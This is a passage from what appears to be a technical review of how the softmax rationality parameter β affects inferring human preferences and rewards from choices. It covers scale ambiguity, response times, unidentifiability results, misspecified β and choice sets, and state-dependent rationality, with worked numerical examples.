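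Ordinary logit software can be used to test whether two sets of choice data differ in more than scale. The analyst fits one set of weights to both data sets, multiplying the variables in one of them by a constant and searching for the constant that fits best. If this joint model fits almost as well as two separate models, the data sets differ at most in scale. The analyst can then test whether the constant differs from 1.

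### The dispute over scale and taste

Economists later tried to separate scale from taste for individuals within a single data set. They often used the mixed logit model, in which each person has their own weights on price, quality and other attributes, usually drawn from a normal distribution. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, considered the objection that much of this apparent variety in taste is really variety in scale, meaning that some people simply choose more randomly than others. In the simplest version of their model, person n has weights

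θₙ = αₙ · (average weights + person n's own deviations),

where αₙ is a positive number that plays the role of β. A more general version applies αₙ to only part of the deviations.

In all ten data sets the researchers used, a model with varying scale beat the mixed logit on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Varying scale also helped describe people who decide almost entirely on one attribute and people who choose almost at random. If some people have large weights on every attribute at once, a natural explanation is that they choose more consistently.

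Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that the data can't support this interpretation. In a logit model whose rewards are linear in the weights, choices depend only on the product θₙ. A mixed logit with correlated weights lets all of a person's weights be large or small together, so it can describe differences in scale without a separate αₙ. They argue that the generalised model fits better only because multiplying two random quantities produces a more flexible distribution.

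Hess and Rose analysed 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between routes that differed in travel time and cost. With normally distributed weights, adding a separate random scale raised the log-likelihood by 307 with one extra parameter, which would usually count as strong evidence that people differ in scale. Hess and Rose then gave the weights a lognormal distribution, which is skewed and always positive. The scale, which multiplies the weights, was also lognormal. The product of two lognormals is another lognormal, so adding the scale no longer changed the shape of the distribution. The gain in log-likelihood fell to less than 3, and the estimated variation in scale was indistinguishable from zero. The lognormal model without a separate scale also fitted better than the normal model with one.

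The Danish data also show that a wrong assumption about scale can distort quantities that don't depend on the unit of reward. A model that attributed all differences between people to scale fitted far better than one that assumed no differences, but it lowered the estimated value of an hour's travel time from 38 kroner to 9.

Hess and Rose make the stronger argument about what the data can identify, and they report that Fiebig and colleagues accept the more flexible distribution as an alternative interpretation. The generalised model may still be useful for predicting purchases, because predictions depend only on the product of rationality and reward size. But its good fit is not evidence that some customers are less rational than others.

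The objection doesn't apply to models such as Swait and Louviere's, which tie scale to something the researcher has measured. Hess and Rose recommend this approach, along with separately measuring how engaged people are with a survey. But an analyst who attributes the effect of fatigue to β must assume that fatigue doesn't also change what people want.

### Ways to fix the unit

The easiest remedy is to choose a unit by convention, as Helzner did by setting the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use another convention to personalise language models. From a user's choices between pairs of outputs, they infer how much the user values each of 16 to 29 quality measures. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, and a separate temperature (the inverse of β) describes the user's consistency. They then blend models that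 each specialise in one quality, using the weights as proportions, so only the weights' relative sizes matter.

Such a convention becomes a real assumption when someone compares users. A person who cares a lot about every quality and a person who hardly cares about any get weights with the same total, and the difference between them goes into β. Shen and colleagues used simulations to test the accuracy of their uncertainty intervals for the weights divided by the temperature, the combination that choices identify. The 90% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time with as few as ten comparisons.

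An option of known value, such as money, can also set the unit. Suppose a person's log-odds of choosing tea are 2 against coffee alone and 1 against coffee plus 50 pence. The 50 pence halves tea's advantage, so the full advantage is worth £1 and β is 2 per pound. This assumes that the person is as consistent about money as about drinks. To compare people, the observer must also assume that a pound is worth the same to everyone, which is implausible if one of them is poor. The observer can avoid using money by assigning the person a calibration reward to pursue, but must then assume that the person adopts it and is equally consistent when pursuing their own goals.

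A prior over β and the rewards also gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the prior no matter how much data there is. Suppose the observer thinks β and the reward difference are independent, gives each Helzner's first prior, which has a median of 1, and then learns from unlimited choices that their product is exactly 2. The estimate of β becomes 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.44 to 4.5. More choices can't narrow this interval, because only the prior distinguishes a high β from a large reward difference.

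### Response times

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so the time they take may reveal something about the strength of their preference. Psychologists usually describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates as a random walk that drifts towards the better option. The person decides when the total reaches one of two barriers. A higher barrier makes the person slower and more accurate.

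*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) sets the drift μ equal to the reward difference and uses the barrier height a to describe caution, which can depend on both the task and the person. Without the response times, the model reduces to the softmax rule for two options. If the walk starts midway between the barriers and its noise has a variance of 1 per second, the standard formulas are

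log-odds = 2 · a · μ,

mean decision time = (a/μ) · tanh(a · μ).

So β equals 2a in this model. Someone with a drift of 1 and a barrier of 1 chooses the better option 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Someone with a drift of 0.5 and a barrier of 2 also chooses it 88% of the time but takes 3.05 seconds. Their choices alone would not distinguish them, but their response times show that the slower person has a weaker preference and a higher β.

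The drift μ and barrier a can be recovered from choices and response times together. If choices of the better option are scored +1 and choices of the other −1, the average score divided by the average time equals μ/a. The log-odds give the product of μ and a, and these two quantities determine both parameters. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that the ratio of average choice to average time matters in many models of decision-making. When its method was applied to an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, including response times changed the estimates of economically relevant parameters.

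The separation assumes that everyone has the same noise. Doubling the reward difference, the barrier and the standard deviation of the noise leaves every choice probability and response time unchanged. The observer therefore replaces an unknown β with an assumption about noise in the brain. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses response times to estimate the average drift across labellers and treats it as the average utility. If one labeller's thinking is twice as noisy as the others', the method counts that person's preferences at half their true strength.

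Response times are also difficult to use in practice. The time a labeller spends on two long answers from a language model is mostly reading time and includes any interruptions. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of how strongly people prefer one answer, but acknowledges that the relationship is complicated.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses response times with much weaker assumptions. It starts from a problem more basic than the scale ambiguity. If the observer knows nothing about the shape of the noise in a person's evaluations, choices don't even reveal which option the person prefers on average. In the paper's example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5% chance of winning 20, and their attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, but the lottery has the higher average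 utility because they value it far more on the occasions when they feel bold. Because softmax has symmetric noise, fitting it to these choices would wrongly imply that the person prefers the certain payment on average.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that a larger difference in utility at the moment of choice produces a faster decision. The observer can then conclude that a person prefers x to y if, for every time limit, the person has chosen x within the limit at least as often as y. In the lottery example, neither option passes this test, because the person chooses the lottery in the fastest fifth of the choices but the certain payment in most choices overall. The observer therefore draws no conclusion instead of a wrong one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test recovers every preference when the noise is symmetric or the person follows a drift-diffusion model.

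Even so, their method doesn't fix the unit of reward. It doesn't restrict how quickly a person decides at a given utility difference, so doubling all the utilities and adjusting that relationship to compensate produces exactly the same data.

### When the planner is unknown

So far, the observer has known at least the form of the rule that turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that knowledge. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Softmax with a particular β is one possible planner. They also assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, so that any remaining ambiguity cannot be due to a shortage of data.

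The policy still doesn't rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. An AI system that acts on the wrong reward may do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward compatible with the policy is at least half the worst regret possible.

A planner that ignores its reward seems absurd, so a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several useless explanations are almost as simple as the policy:

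- The person has no preferences and just follows the policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes, and greedily maximises it.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes, and greedily minimises reward.

A preference for simplicity therefore can't exclude them.

Choices alone also don't distinguish a reward from its opposite. A person who perfectly maximises a reward behaves identically to one who perfectly minimises its opposite, and the program that describes the minimiser needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Softmax has the same symmetry. Our tea drinker's choices fit both β = 2 with a 1-unit preference for tea and β = −2 with a 1-unit preference for coffee. Researchers who require β to be positive exclude the second explanation by assumption.

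Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the useless ones. A realistic planner would have to specify every human bias in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for things, and apparently does so more for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't prove that no short description exists. Even if one exists, the problem with opposite rewards remains, because its proof doesn't depend on the conjecture.

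### Replies and attempts to learn biases

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open that inferring preferences may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An AI system could use them too, if researchers can state them.

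Another option is to look inside the decision-maker. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The calculation behind the call differs in the two cases, so seeing it could show which explanation is right. But the observer would have to know which parts of Alice's brain represent her cards and which represent Bob's manner.

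Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network to try to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the opposite reward, so each of their two methods added a further assumption. In one, the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. In the other, the person is close to optimal, so the network first learns to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts to the person's behaviour.

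Both methods were tested in grid mazes on 12 kinds of simulated people, some of whom were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. The table shows the average share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned by maximizing the inferred reward.

| What the observer assumes | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67% |
| The person follows softmax | 80% |
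| Rewards are known in some tasks | 90% |
| The person is close to optimal, with the details learned | 86% |
| Nothing about how good the person's choices are | −4% or 3%, depending on the training method |

Without the near-optimal starting point, the inferred rewards were worthless, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The network still predicted behaviour well. When the simulated person was optimal, one version without that starting point predicted 72% of the person's actions in new mazes, compared with 64% for the same method with it. A system can therefore predict someone's actions accurately without correctly inferring what they want.

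The benefits of learning the planner were also smaller than they appear in the table. All five rows use a neural network that only approximates planning. For an optimal person, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need to combine learning with knowledge of specific human biases. Better networks might reduce the approximation error, but researchers would still need to make an assumption about how good people's choices are. Shah and colleagues also used no human data.

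A known bias can even help an observer infer what a person prefers. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person must decide whether to risk falling into a hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so the observer cannot tell which one they prefer. An overly optimistic person heads for the larger one, which shows the observer their preference.

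But knowing a person's bias isn't always enough to infer what is best for them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a reward of 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the person would rather go home. Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows the discounting rule and such a person's complete policy generally can't infer enough about the reward to work out the best course of action.

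## What a wrong estimate does to the inferred rewards

An observer who assumes the wrong β gives each choice the wrong weight as evidence. Suppose the observer considers two equally likely hypotheses, that left is better by 1 unit and that right is better by 1 unit, and the person picks left six times out of ten. Each choice of left multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by exp(β), and each choice of right divides them by the same factor. The four choices of right cancel four choices of left, so the final odds are exp(2β).

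The β that best fits a 60% share is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which gives the observer a belief of 0.69 that left is better. That belief rises to 0.88 if the observer assumes β = 1, and to 0.99995 if the observer assumes β = 5.

The last observer is almost certain because a person with β = 5 picks the worse option only 0.7% of the time. If left is better, the person made four mistakes, and if right is better, six. Even four mistakes would happen less than once in a million tests at this β, but six are about 22,000 times less likely than four, and Bayes' rule only compares the two hypotheses with each other. Because the observer fixes β at 5, it can't consider the possibility that the person often picks the worse option.

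Now suppose that left is better and the person's true β is 0.41. In 17% of ten-choice tests, the person picks right more often than left. An observer who assumes β = 5 then becomes at least 99.995% certain of the wrong answer. An observer who assumes 0.41 also leans the wrong way in those tests, but with appropriate confidence. After a six-to-four split, this observer gives the majority choice a 69% chance of being the better option, and it is the better option in 69% of all such splits.

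This matters when an action is risky. Suppose an action gains 1 unit if left is better and loses 10 if right is better, so it is worth taking only if the probability that left is better is above 0.91. After seeing left chosen six times in ten, the observers with β = 0.41 and β = 1 don't take the action. The observer with β = 5 takes it and, at the true odds, loses 2.4 units on average.

Underestimating β has a milder effect here. The observer learns in the right direction, but slowly. If the person's β is 5 and the observer assumes 0.41, the observer needs to see 13 choices of left to become as certain as a single one justifies.

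### Distorted weights

With two mirror-image hypotheses, a wrong β changes only the observer's confidence, but with a richer set of candidate rewards it can also change what the observer concludes, even from unlimited data. This doesn't happen if the observer lets the size of the rewards vary freely, because the inferred rewards then just come out too large or too small (the scale ambiguity). But many methods fix the size in advance. In the grid experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, the squares of the four colour rewards always add up to 1.

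Suppose a person choosing flats gives quiet a weight of 0.8 and light a weight of 0.6, and has β = 1. In half of the comparisons the flats differ by one unit of quiet, and in the other half they differ by one unit of light. The person picks the quieter flat 69% of the time and the lighter one 65% of the time. An observer who sees unlimited choices and requires the squared weights to add up to 1 infers the following.

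| Assumed β | Weight on quiet | Weight on light |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Assuming a third of the true β does almost no harm, but assuming three times the true β halves the inferred relative importance of light. When β is large, the log-likelihood of a reward is roughly −β times the total that the person's choices gave up, measured in that reward. The observer therefore favours the reward under which the person's apparent mistakes gave up the least. This person picks the darker flat slightly more often than the noisier one, so that total is smallest if light doesn't matter.

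### Three propositions about erring low

Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β when no good estimate is available, and they support this with three propositions. Each is partly true, but none holds in full generality.

When a person chooses optimally, the true reward is not always a maximum-likelihood estimate, although Ghosal and colleagues published a proof that it is, whatever β the observer assumes. Their proof maximises exp(β · r(a)) for the chosen option a, which is only the numerator of the softmax formula. It leaves out the sum over the choice set, which also depends on the reward. Suppose a is better than b by 0.1, the observer also considers a reward that makes it better by 1, and the person chooses a. At β = 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 0.52 and the false one gives it 0.73, so the false reward fits better.

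The proposition holds when all the candidates assign the same values to the options but in different orders, as in the left-or-right example. The sum is then the same for every candidate, and an optimal choice favours the candidates that rank it first. The weaker claim that holds in general is that a single optimal choice can shift the odds against the true reward by at most a factor of n, however wrong the assumed β is, because the best of n options always has a probability of at least 1/n under the true reward.

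According to the second proposition, the observer becomes more confident as the assumed β rises. The proof compares β = 0, where the observer's belief stays at the prior, with the limit of infinite β, where the observer rules out every reward under which the choice was a mistake. Between these extremes, confidence can fall as well as rise, because a high β makes a choice strong evidence about which option is best but weak evidence about how much better it is. In the example with differences of 0.1 and 1, the belief in the larger difference is 0.50 at β = 0 and 0.61 at β = 5, then falls back toward 0.50 as β grows further, because a perfectly consistent person takes a in both cases.

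The third proposition is that if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as the assumed β rises. The proof only shows that a mistake losing an amount L of true reward has probability at most exp(−β · L). The probability itself can rise at first. With options worth 1, 0.9 and 0, for example, the second-best choice is most probable at β = 2.2. A lower likelihood for the true reward also harms the inference only if some false reward explains the mistake better.

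The first and third results together still support the conclusion that a mistake can mislead the observer without limit as the assumed β grows, while the effect of an optimal choice is bounded.

### Fitted, default and true β

Ghosal and colleagues tested how much a wrong estimate of β matters in their ten-by-ten grids. After the calibration phase, the simulated person answered five queries about a reward that the observer didn't know. The observer used the fitted β, a default of 1, or the true value to infer a probability for each of 1,000 candidate rewards, then planned the route with the highest expected reward. The researchers measured regret on a scale where 0 means the route was as good as one planned with the true reward, and 1 means it was no better than random movement.

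The fitted β performed about as well as the true one for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. The default β of 1 was much worse when the simulated person was very noisy and 1 was therefore a large overestimate. When the person's β was above 1, the default was an underestimate, but it barely increased regret.

The underestimate did make the inferred colour rewards less accurate. Their average squared error was higher with the default β than with the fitted value, even where regret was the same. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this can happen because adding a constant to every reward can leave the best behaviour unchanged. Averaging is another likely cause. An observer who assumes a low β remains unsure among many candidates, and the average of many different candidates is closer to zero than any one of them. The average can still have the right direction and so give the best route. A low β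 is therefore safer for choosing a route than for measuring how much someone cares about something.

The study with seven people gave similar results over 35 trials. Fitting β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02), where the grid moved six steps a second and kept sliding if the participant pressed nothing. The difference for comparisons was not significant (p = 0.34), but the sample is too small to show that fitting makes no difference there. The default β of 1 was probably too low for the near-perfect comparison answers, and an underestimate should do little harm. The largest benefit came when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). Each person contributed five trials, so the p-values are too small if the tests treated all 35 as independent.

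More recently, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a wrong β in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presents a method for inferring a probability distribution over rewards in large environments. In an additional experiment in gridworlds, they simulated demonstrators at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and ran the method on each demonstrator under each of the four assumed values. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. With more data, this advantage shrank and the true β explained the behaviour better, but a slight underestimate was still preferable to an overestimate.

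The experiment measured success by how much probability the learner gave to the best action, compared with the demonstrator, so it does not directly test regret or the accuracy of the inferred rewards. It is also surprising that a wrong β could beat the right one, because acting on the true β gives the highest expected reward if the prior and the softmax model are correct and the computation is exact. The advantage of a deliberate underestimate must therefore come from the approximations, the prior or the measure. Bajgar and colleagues say that a low β acts as regularisation, meaning that it stops the method from fitting a few demonstrations too closely.

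An observer who doesn't know β can also consider several values instead of settling on a low one. In the left-or-right example, suppose the observer initially considers 0.41, 1 and 5 equally likely. Six lefts in ten choices nearly rule out β = 5, because four mistakes would be so improbable at that value, and the observer's probability that left is better becomes 0.76. This works only because the observer knows that the options differ by 1 unit.

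### When the mistakes are biases

People's mistakes are often systematic, but a model that leaves out the bias treats them as random when β is fitted. Suppose a person picks the better option 90% of the time when both rewards are immediate, but only 30% of the time when the better reward comes later. A calibration test with equal numbers of each kind of question gives 60% correct answers, so β = 0.41 if the options differ by 1 unit. The observer then watches ten choices between an early reward and a late one that is really better, and the person takes the early one seven times. With the fitted β, the observer's belief that the early reward is better is 0.84. With β = 2.2, which fits the immediate choices alone, it is 0.9998. The lower β makes the observer less certain of the wrong conclusion but cannot reverse it.

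Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with myopia (caring too little about the future), optimism or pessimism, or an extremal bias (giving too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience). Each simulated person applied softmax with β = 1 to the distorted values.

For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the myopic and extremal biases but not for optimism. When a person was myopic and also had the extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for an observer who knew the biases exactly. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures are not clearly different. Fitting β also helped with comparisons made by a myopic person, but it made little difference for decisions about when to stop a robot. In a simple driving simulator, it had similar benefits for the myopic and extremal biases.

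Much of this benefit seems to come from not overestimating β, so a low guess can achieve part of it without calibration. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default from 1 to 0.5, the results for myopic demonstrations moved closer to those with the fitted β. Raising the default to 5 made them worse.

To find out why fitting failed in some cases, the researchers compared the biased behaviour with the softmax behaviour that each candidate reward would produce. Under extreme optimism or pessimism, all the candidates were about equally far from matching what the person did. Under extreme myopia, the candidates matched well, but nearly equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the behaviour which was right. A softmax model can therefore fit a person's actions closely, with a β that stays the same across rewards, and still not identify what the person wants.

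The damage also depends on more than the size of the modelling error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small biases chosen by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. This is possible when very different rewards predict almost the same behaviour. If one reward predicts that a person goes left 60% of the time and a completely different one predicts 61%, a bias of one percentage point is enough to make the wrong reward fit better, even with unlimited data. Under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error.

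A bias can also help the observer infer rewards if the observer models it correctly, as with the optimist who risked falling into the hole. In all three environments in *Human irrationality*, some types and amounts of irrationality led to better inferences than rational behaviour, provided the observer knew the type and amount. The paper proves that, for some biases, seeing the biased behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward more than seeing rational behaviour does, by an arbitrarily large factor.

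Ordinary softmax noise can have the same benefit. A perfectly consistent person always takes a over b, whether a is better by 0.1 or by 1. A person with β = 5 takes a 62% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 1, so an observer who knows β can estimate the strength of the preference from repeated choices.

Unmodelled biases can distort the inferred rewards. A myopic choice can be good evidence for an observer who knows about the myopia, but can mislead one who treats it as noise. An observer who fits the rationality parameter β is between these cases, because they can estimate how far to trust the choices but not in which direction the choices err.

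### Which feedback to ask for

In a demonstration, the person selects one course of action from a large number, whereas a comparison offers only two. Ghosal and colleagues found that this makes demonstrations more informative than comparisons only if the person is consistent enough. At low values of β, comparisons are more informative, even when β is the same for both.

A restaurant menu illustrates the reason. Suppose the menu has 20 dishes, and a person's favourite is worth 1 to them while every other dish is worth 0. The observer knows that the favourite is one of four dishes. The observer can let the person order freely from the whole menu, which resembles a demonstration, or offer a choice between two of the four candidates. The table shows how much information the observer can expect from one answer in each case. Learning the favourite for certain would provide 2 bits.

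| β | Free choice from 20 dishes | Choice between two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 2 | 0.27 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

At β = 1, the person orders one of the 16 irrelevant dishes 74% of the time, and the observer learns nothing from those orders. The comparison removes those dishes, but half the time it also leaves out the favourite, and the answer is then random. At β = 5, the person usually orders the favourite when free to do so, and the restriction to two dishes becomes the bigger handicap. Ghosal and colleagues construct an artificial example with the same trade-off, in which the balance shifts sharply around β = 1.

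Ghosal and colleagues' result counts against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and then refining the inferred reward with comparisons, at least for people who demonstrate poorly. But they measure information per answer, and acknowledge that they ignore the time and effort each type of feedback takes.

An active learning system usually asks the question with the highest expected information. A wrong β distorts both its choice of question and its interpretation of the answer. Suppose the person in the restaurant has β = 1 and the system assumes 5. The system lets the person order freely because it expects 1.65 bits of information from the order, although a comparison would have revealed more. If the person then orders one of the four candidates, the system becomes 98% sure that this is the favourite, when the correct belief is 48%.

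To separate the two effects, Ghosal and colleagues set the β for choosing questions and the β for interpreting answers independently, each to either the correct value or a default. In one test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1. The β used to choose questions mattered a great deal here, because the default did not reflect that comparisons were by far the most reliable feedback. In another test, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the default was 10. Choosing questions with the wrong β did less harm, because the system still selected mainly demonstrations, which were the most reliable feedback. The main problem was that it gave the answers far too much weight.

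The first of these tests also shows a limit to the advice to err on the low side. Underestimating β is cautious when the system interprets an answer, but if β is underestimated for only one kind of feedback, the system may stop requesting the feedback that would help most. Choosing between kinds of feedback requires knowing how their values of β compare.

### Duplicate options and wrong choice sets

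Every softmax calculation depends on the choice set. If the observer gets that set wrong, the error distorts the estimate of β, the inferred rewards, or both.

Duplicate options are the simplest case. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 0, and the person chooses between them with rationality β. The observer lists the worse option n times, for example as n nearly identical routes, but the person treats these as one. Softmax predicts that the worse option will be chosen more often when it is listed more times. Because it isn't, the person seems more consistent than they are, and the fitted value is β + ln n. With β = 1 and three copies, the estimate is 2.10. If the better option is listed three times instead, the estimate is β − ln n, or −0.10, and the person seems to do slightly worse than chance.

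If the observer takes β as given, duplicates distort the inferred rewards instead. In the online study by Bobu and colleagues, the group that saw one path on the left and three on the right went left 41% of the time. A softmax observer would infer log-odds of 0.73 for the left path over each right path, which at β = 1 is a fairly strong preference. In the group that saw one path on each side, the log-odds of going left were −0.10, so people were nearly indifferent.

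Duplicates also change how much the observer learns from a single demonstration. Suppose β = 1, and the observer knows that one side is better by 1 unit but thinks left and right are equally likely to be that side. If each side has one route, seeing the person take either route raises the belief that its side is better to 0.73. If the left has one route and the right has nine similar ones, seeing the person go left raises the belief that left is better to 0.86, but seeing them go right raises the belief that right is better to only 0.56. Bobu and colleagues call the error over-learning when the person goes left and under-learning when they go right. When a person gives several demonstrations, those with few similar alternatives can largely determine the inferred rewards.

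This is hard to avoid with physical movements, because a robot arm can follow infinitely many paths and a computer has to work with a sample of them. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug through tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. They repeated the inference with ten different samples of possible paths, using both softmax and their own model, which gives less weight to paths that resemble many others. In the laptop task, the rewards inferred by softmax from one demonstration varied more between samples than those inferred by their model when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 paths. With 300 or more paths, the difference disappeared. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, softmax was more consistent than their model at the smallest sample size, possibly because the same few demonstrations in sparse regions dominated every time.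 The tests measured only consistency, since nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

The observer may also get the choice set wrong, by including options the person didn't have or missing some they did. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) compares a robot that assumes the wrong choice set with one that assumes the right one. Under certain conditions, the expected loss from the error is zero, because it helps as much as it hurts on average. In other cases, the robot can infer nearly the opposite of the truth.

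A train journey shows how the worst case can arise. A traveller dislikes changing trains and dislikes paying, and each change or £20 spent lowers her reward by 1 unit. The direct train for £20 has sold out. She can take a train with one change for £40, worth −3, or one with two changes for £60, worth −5, and she takes the first. Suppose an observer considers only two possibilities, that she dislikes changes and expense or that she likes them just as strongly. If the observer knows which two trains she chose between and assumes β = 1, he assigns a probability of 0.88 to her disliking them. If he wrongly thinks she chose between the £40 train and the direct one, he instead assigns a probability of 0.88 to her liking them. At β = 5, that mistaken probability rises to 0.99995.

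An observer who already knows her tastes, but not that the train was sold out, will instead lower the estimate of β, because she appears to have taken an option worth −3 when one worth −1 was available. Listing good options that a person could not take makes them look less rational, and leaving out good options that they passed over makes them look more rational.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* suggests designing the assumed choice set so that likely errors do little harm, and having the robot check with the person when a choice looks unrealistic. A robot that compares only two hypotheses at a fixed β will always find that one fits better, so to recognize an unrealistic choice it must also check whether the better hypothesis makes the observed choices at all probable.

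## Rationality that varies with state

Someone who compares prices carefully in the morning may choose almost at random when tired. State-dependent rationality, written β(s), allows for this by making the rationality parameter a function of the state s in which the person chooses. The state can include anything the observer records, such as the time of day, the road surface a driver is on or the question a labeller is answering. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for example, β varies between comparisons according to how reliable the answer is likely to be.

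Lerner (2024) notes in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* that skill may also depend on the manoeuvre a person is attempting or on their mood. He prefers to model skill as depending on state because this keeps the computation manageable and because the state often shows where a situation becomes noisy or unfamiliar.

### Two formulas with one name

The usual model of sequential choice multiplies the Q-value of each action by a constant β, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does. Letting the constant vary gives what we can call the action formula:

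P(a | s) ∝ exp(β(s) · Q(s, a)).

Here β(s) determines how reliably the person picks the better action while in state s.

Lerner starts from whole trajectories instead. In his trajectory formula, β(s) multiplies the reward of each state along the way:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) · r(s)),

where the sum runs over the states in the trajectory. (He works with costs, so his exponent has a minus sign.)

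In the trajectory formula, β(s) and r(s) appear only as a product. A person with rationality β(s) and reward r(s) therefore follows every trajectory with the same probability as a person with constant rationality β₀ and reward β(s) · r(s)/β₀, for any positive β₀. A low β(s) moves the reward of a state towards zero, so it describes a person who is indifferent to being there rather than clumsy there.

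Lerner acknowledges that a suitable cost function can produce any distribution over trajectories, which seems to make an extra parameter redundant. He argues that separating the parameter from the cost function may still give a more natural description that is easier to fit and interpret.

The example of a driver approaching an icy bridge shows how the formulas differ. At a junction, she can cross the bridge or take a dry detour, which is worth −1 because of the delay. On the bridge, she can hold her lane, worth 0, or slide into the barrier, worth −4. Her β is 2 on dry roads, including at the junction, and lower on the ice.

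With β = 0.25 on the ice, the action formula gives log-odds of 0.25 × 4 = 1 for holding her lane, so she slides into the barrier on 27% of crossings. The trajectory formula also gives 27%, because a clean crossing has weight 1 and a crossing with a slide has weight exp(−1), or 0.37. The predictions match, so an observer who only watches her steer can't tell which formula is right.

Under the trajectory formula, the detour has weight exp(−2), or 0.14, so she takes the bridge 91% of the time. She behaves exactly like a driver with β = 2 everywhere who steers just as well on ice but minds a scrape only half as much as the detour. If her β on the ice falls further, scrapes affect her choice even less, and she takes the bridge more often.

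### Whether people foresee their own lapses

Under the action formula, the driver's choice of route also depends on how she expects to drive on the ice. The Q-value of taking the bridge includes what happens after the junction, so the observer must decide whether she knows that she steers badly on the ice.

She may plan as if she will drive perfectly, which makes the bridge worth 0. She may foresee her slides, in which case the bridge is worth 0.27 × (−4) = −1.08 and the detour is slightly better. Or she may follow the "soft" Q-values of an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. The table compares these versions with the trajectory formula.

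| | β = 2 on the ice | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides into the barrier, once on the bridge | 0.03% | 27% | 40% |
| Takes the bridge: trajectory formula | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| Takes the bridge: action formula, expects to drive perfectly | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Takes the bridge: action formula, foresees her slides | 88% | 46% | 23% |
| Takes the bridge: action formula, soft Q-values | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |

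Only the driver who foresees her slides avoids the ice because she drives badly on it. The soft agent favors the ice for that same reason, since it receives a bonus of 1/β for each unit of entropy, which is largest where β is lowest. At β = 0.25, the bridge has a soft value of 1.25, even though no outcome there is worth more than 0.

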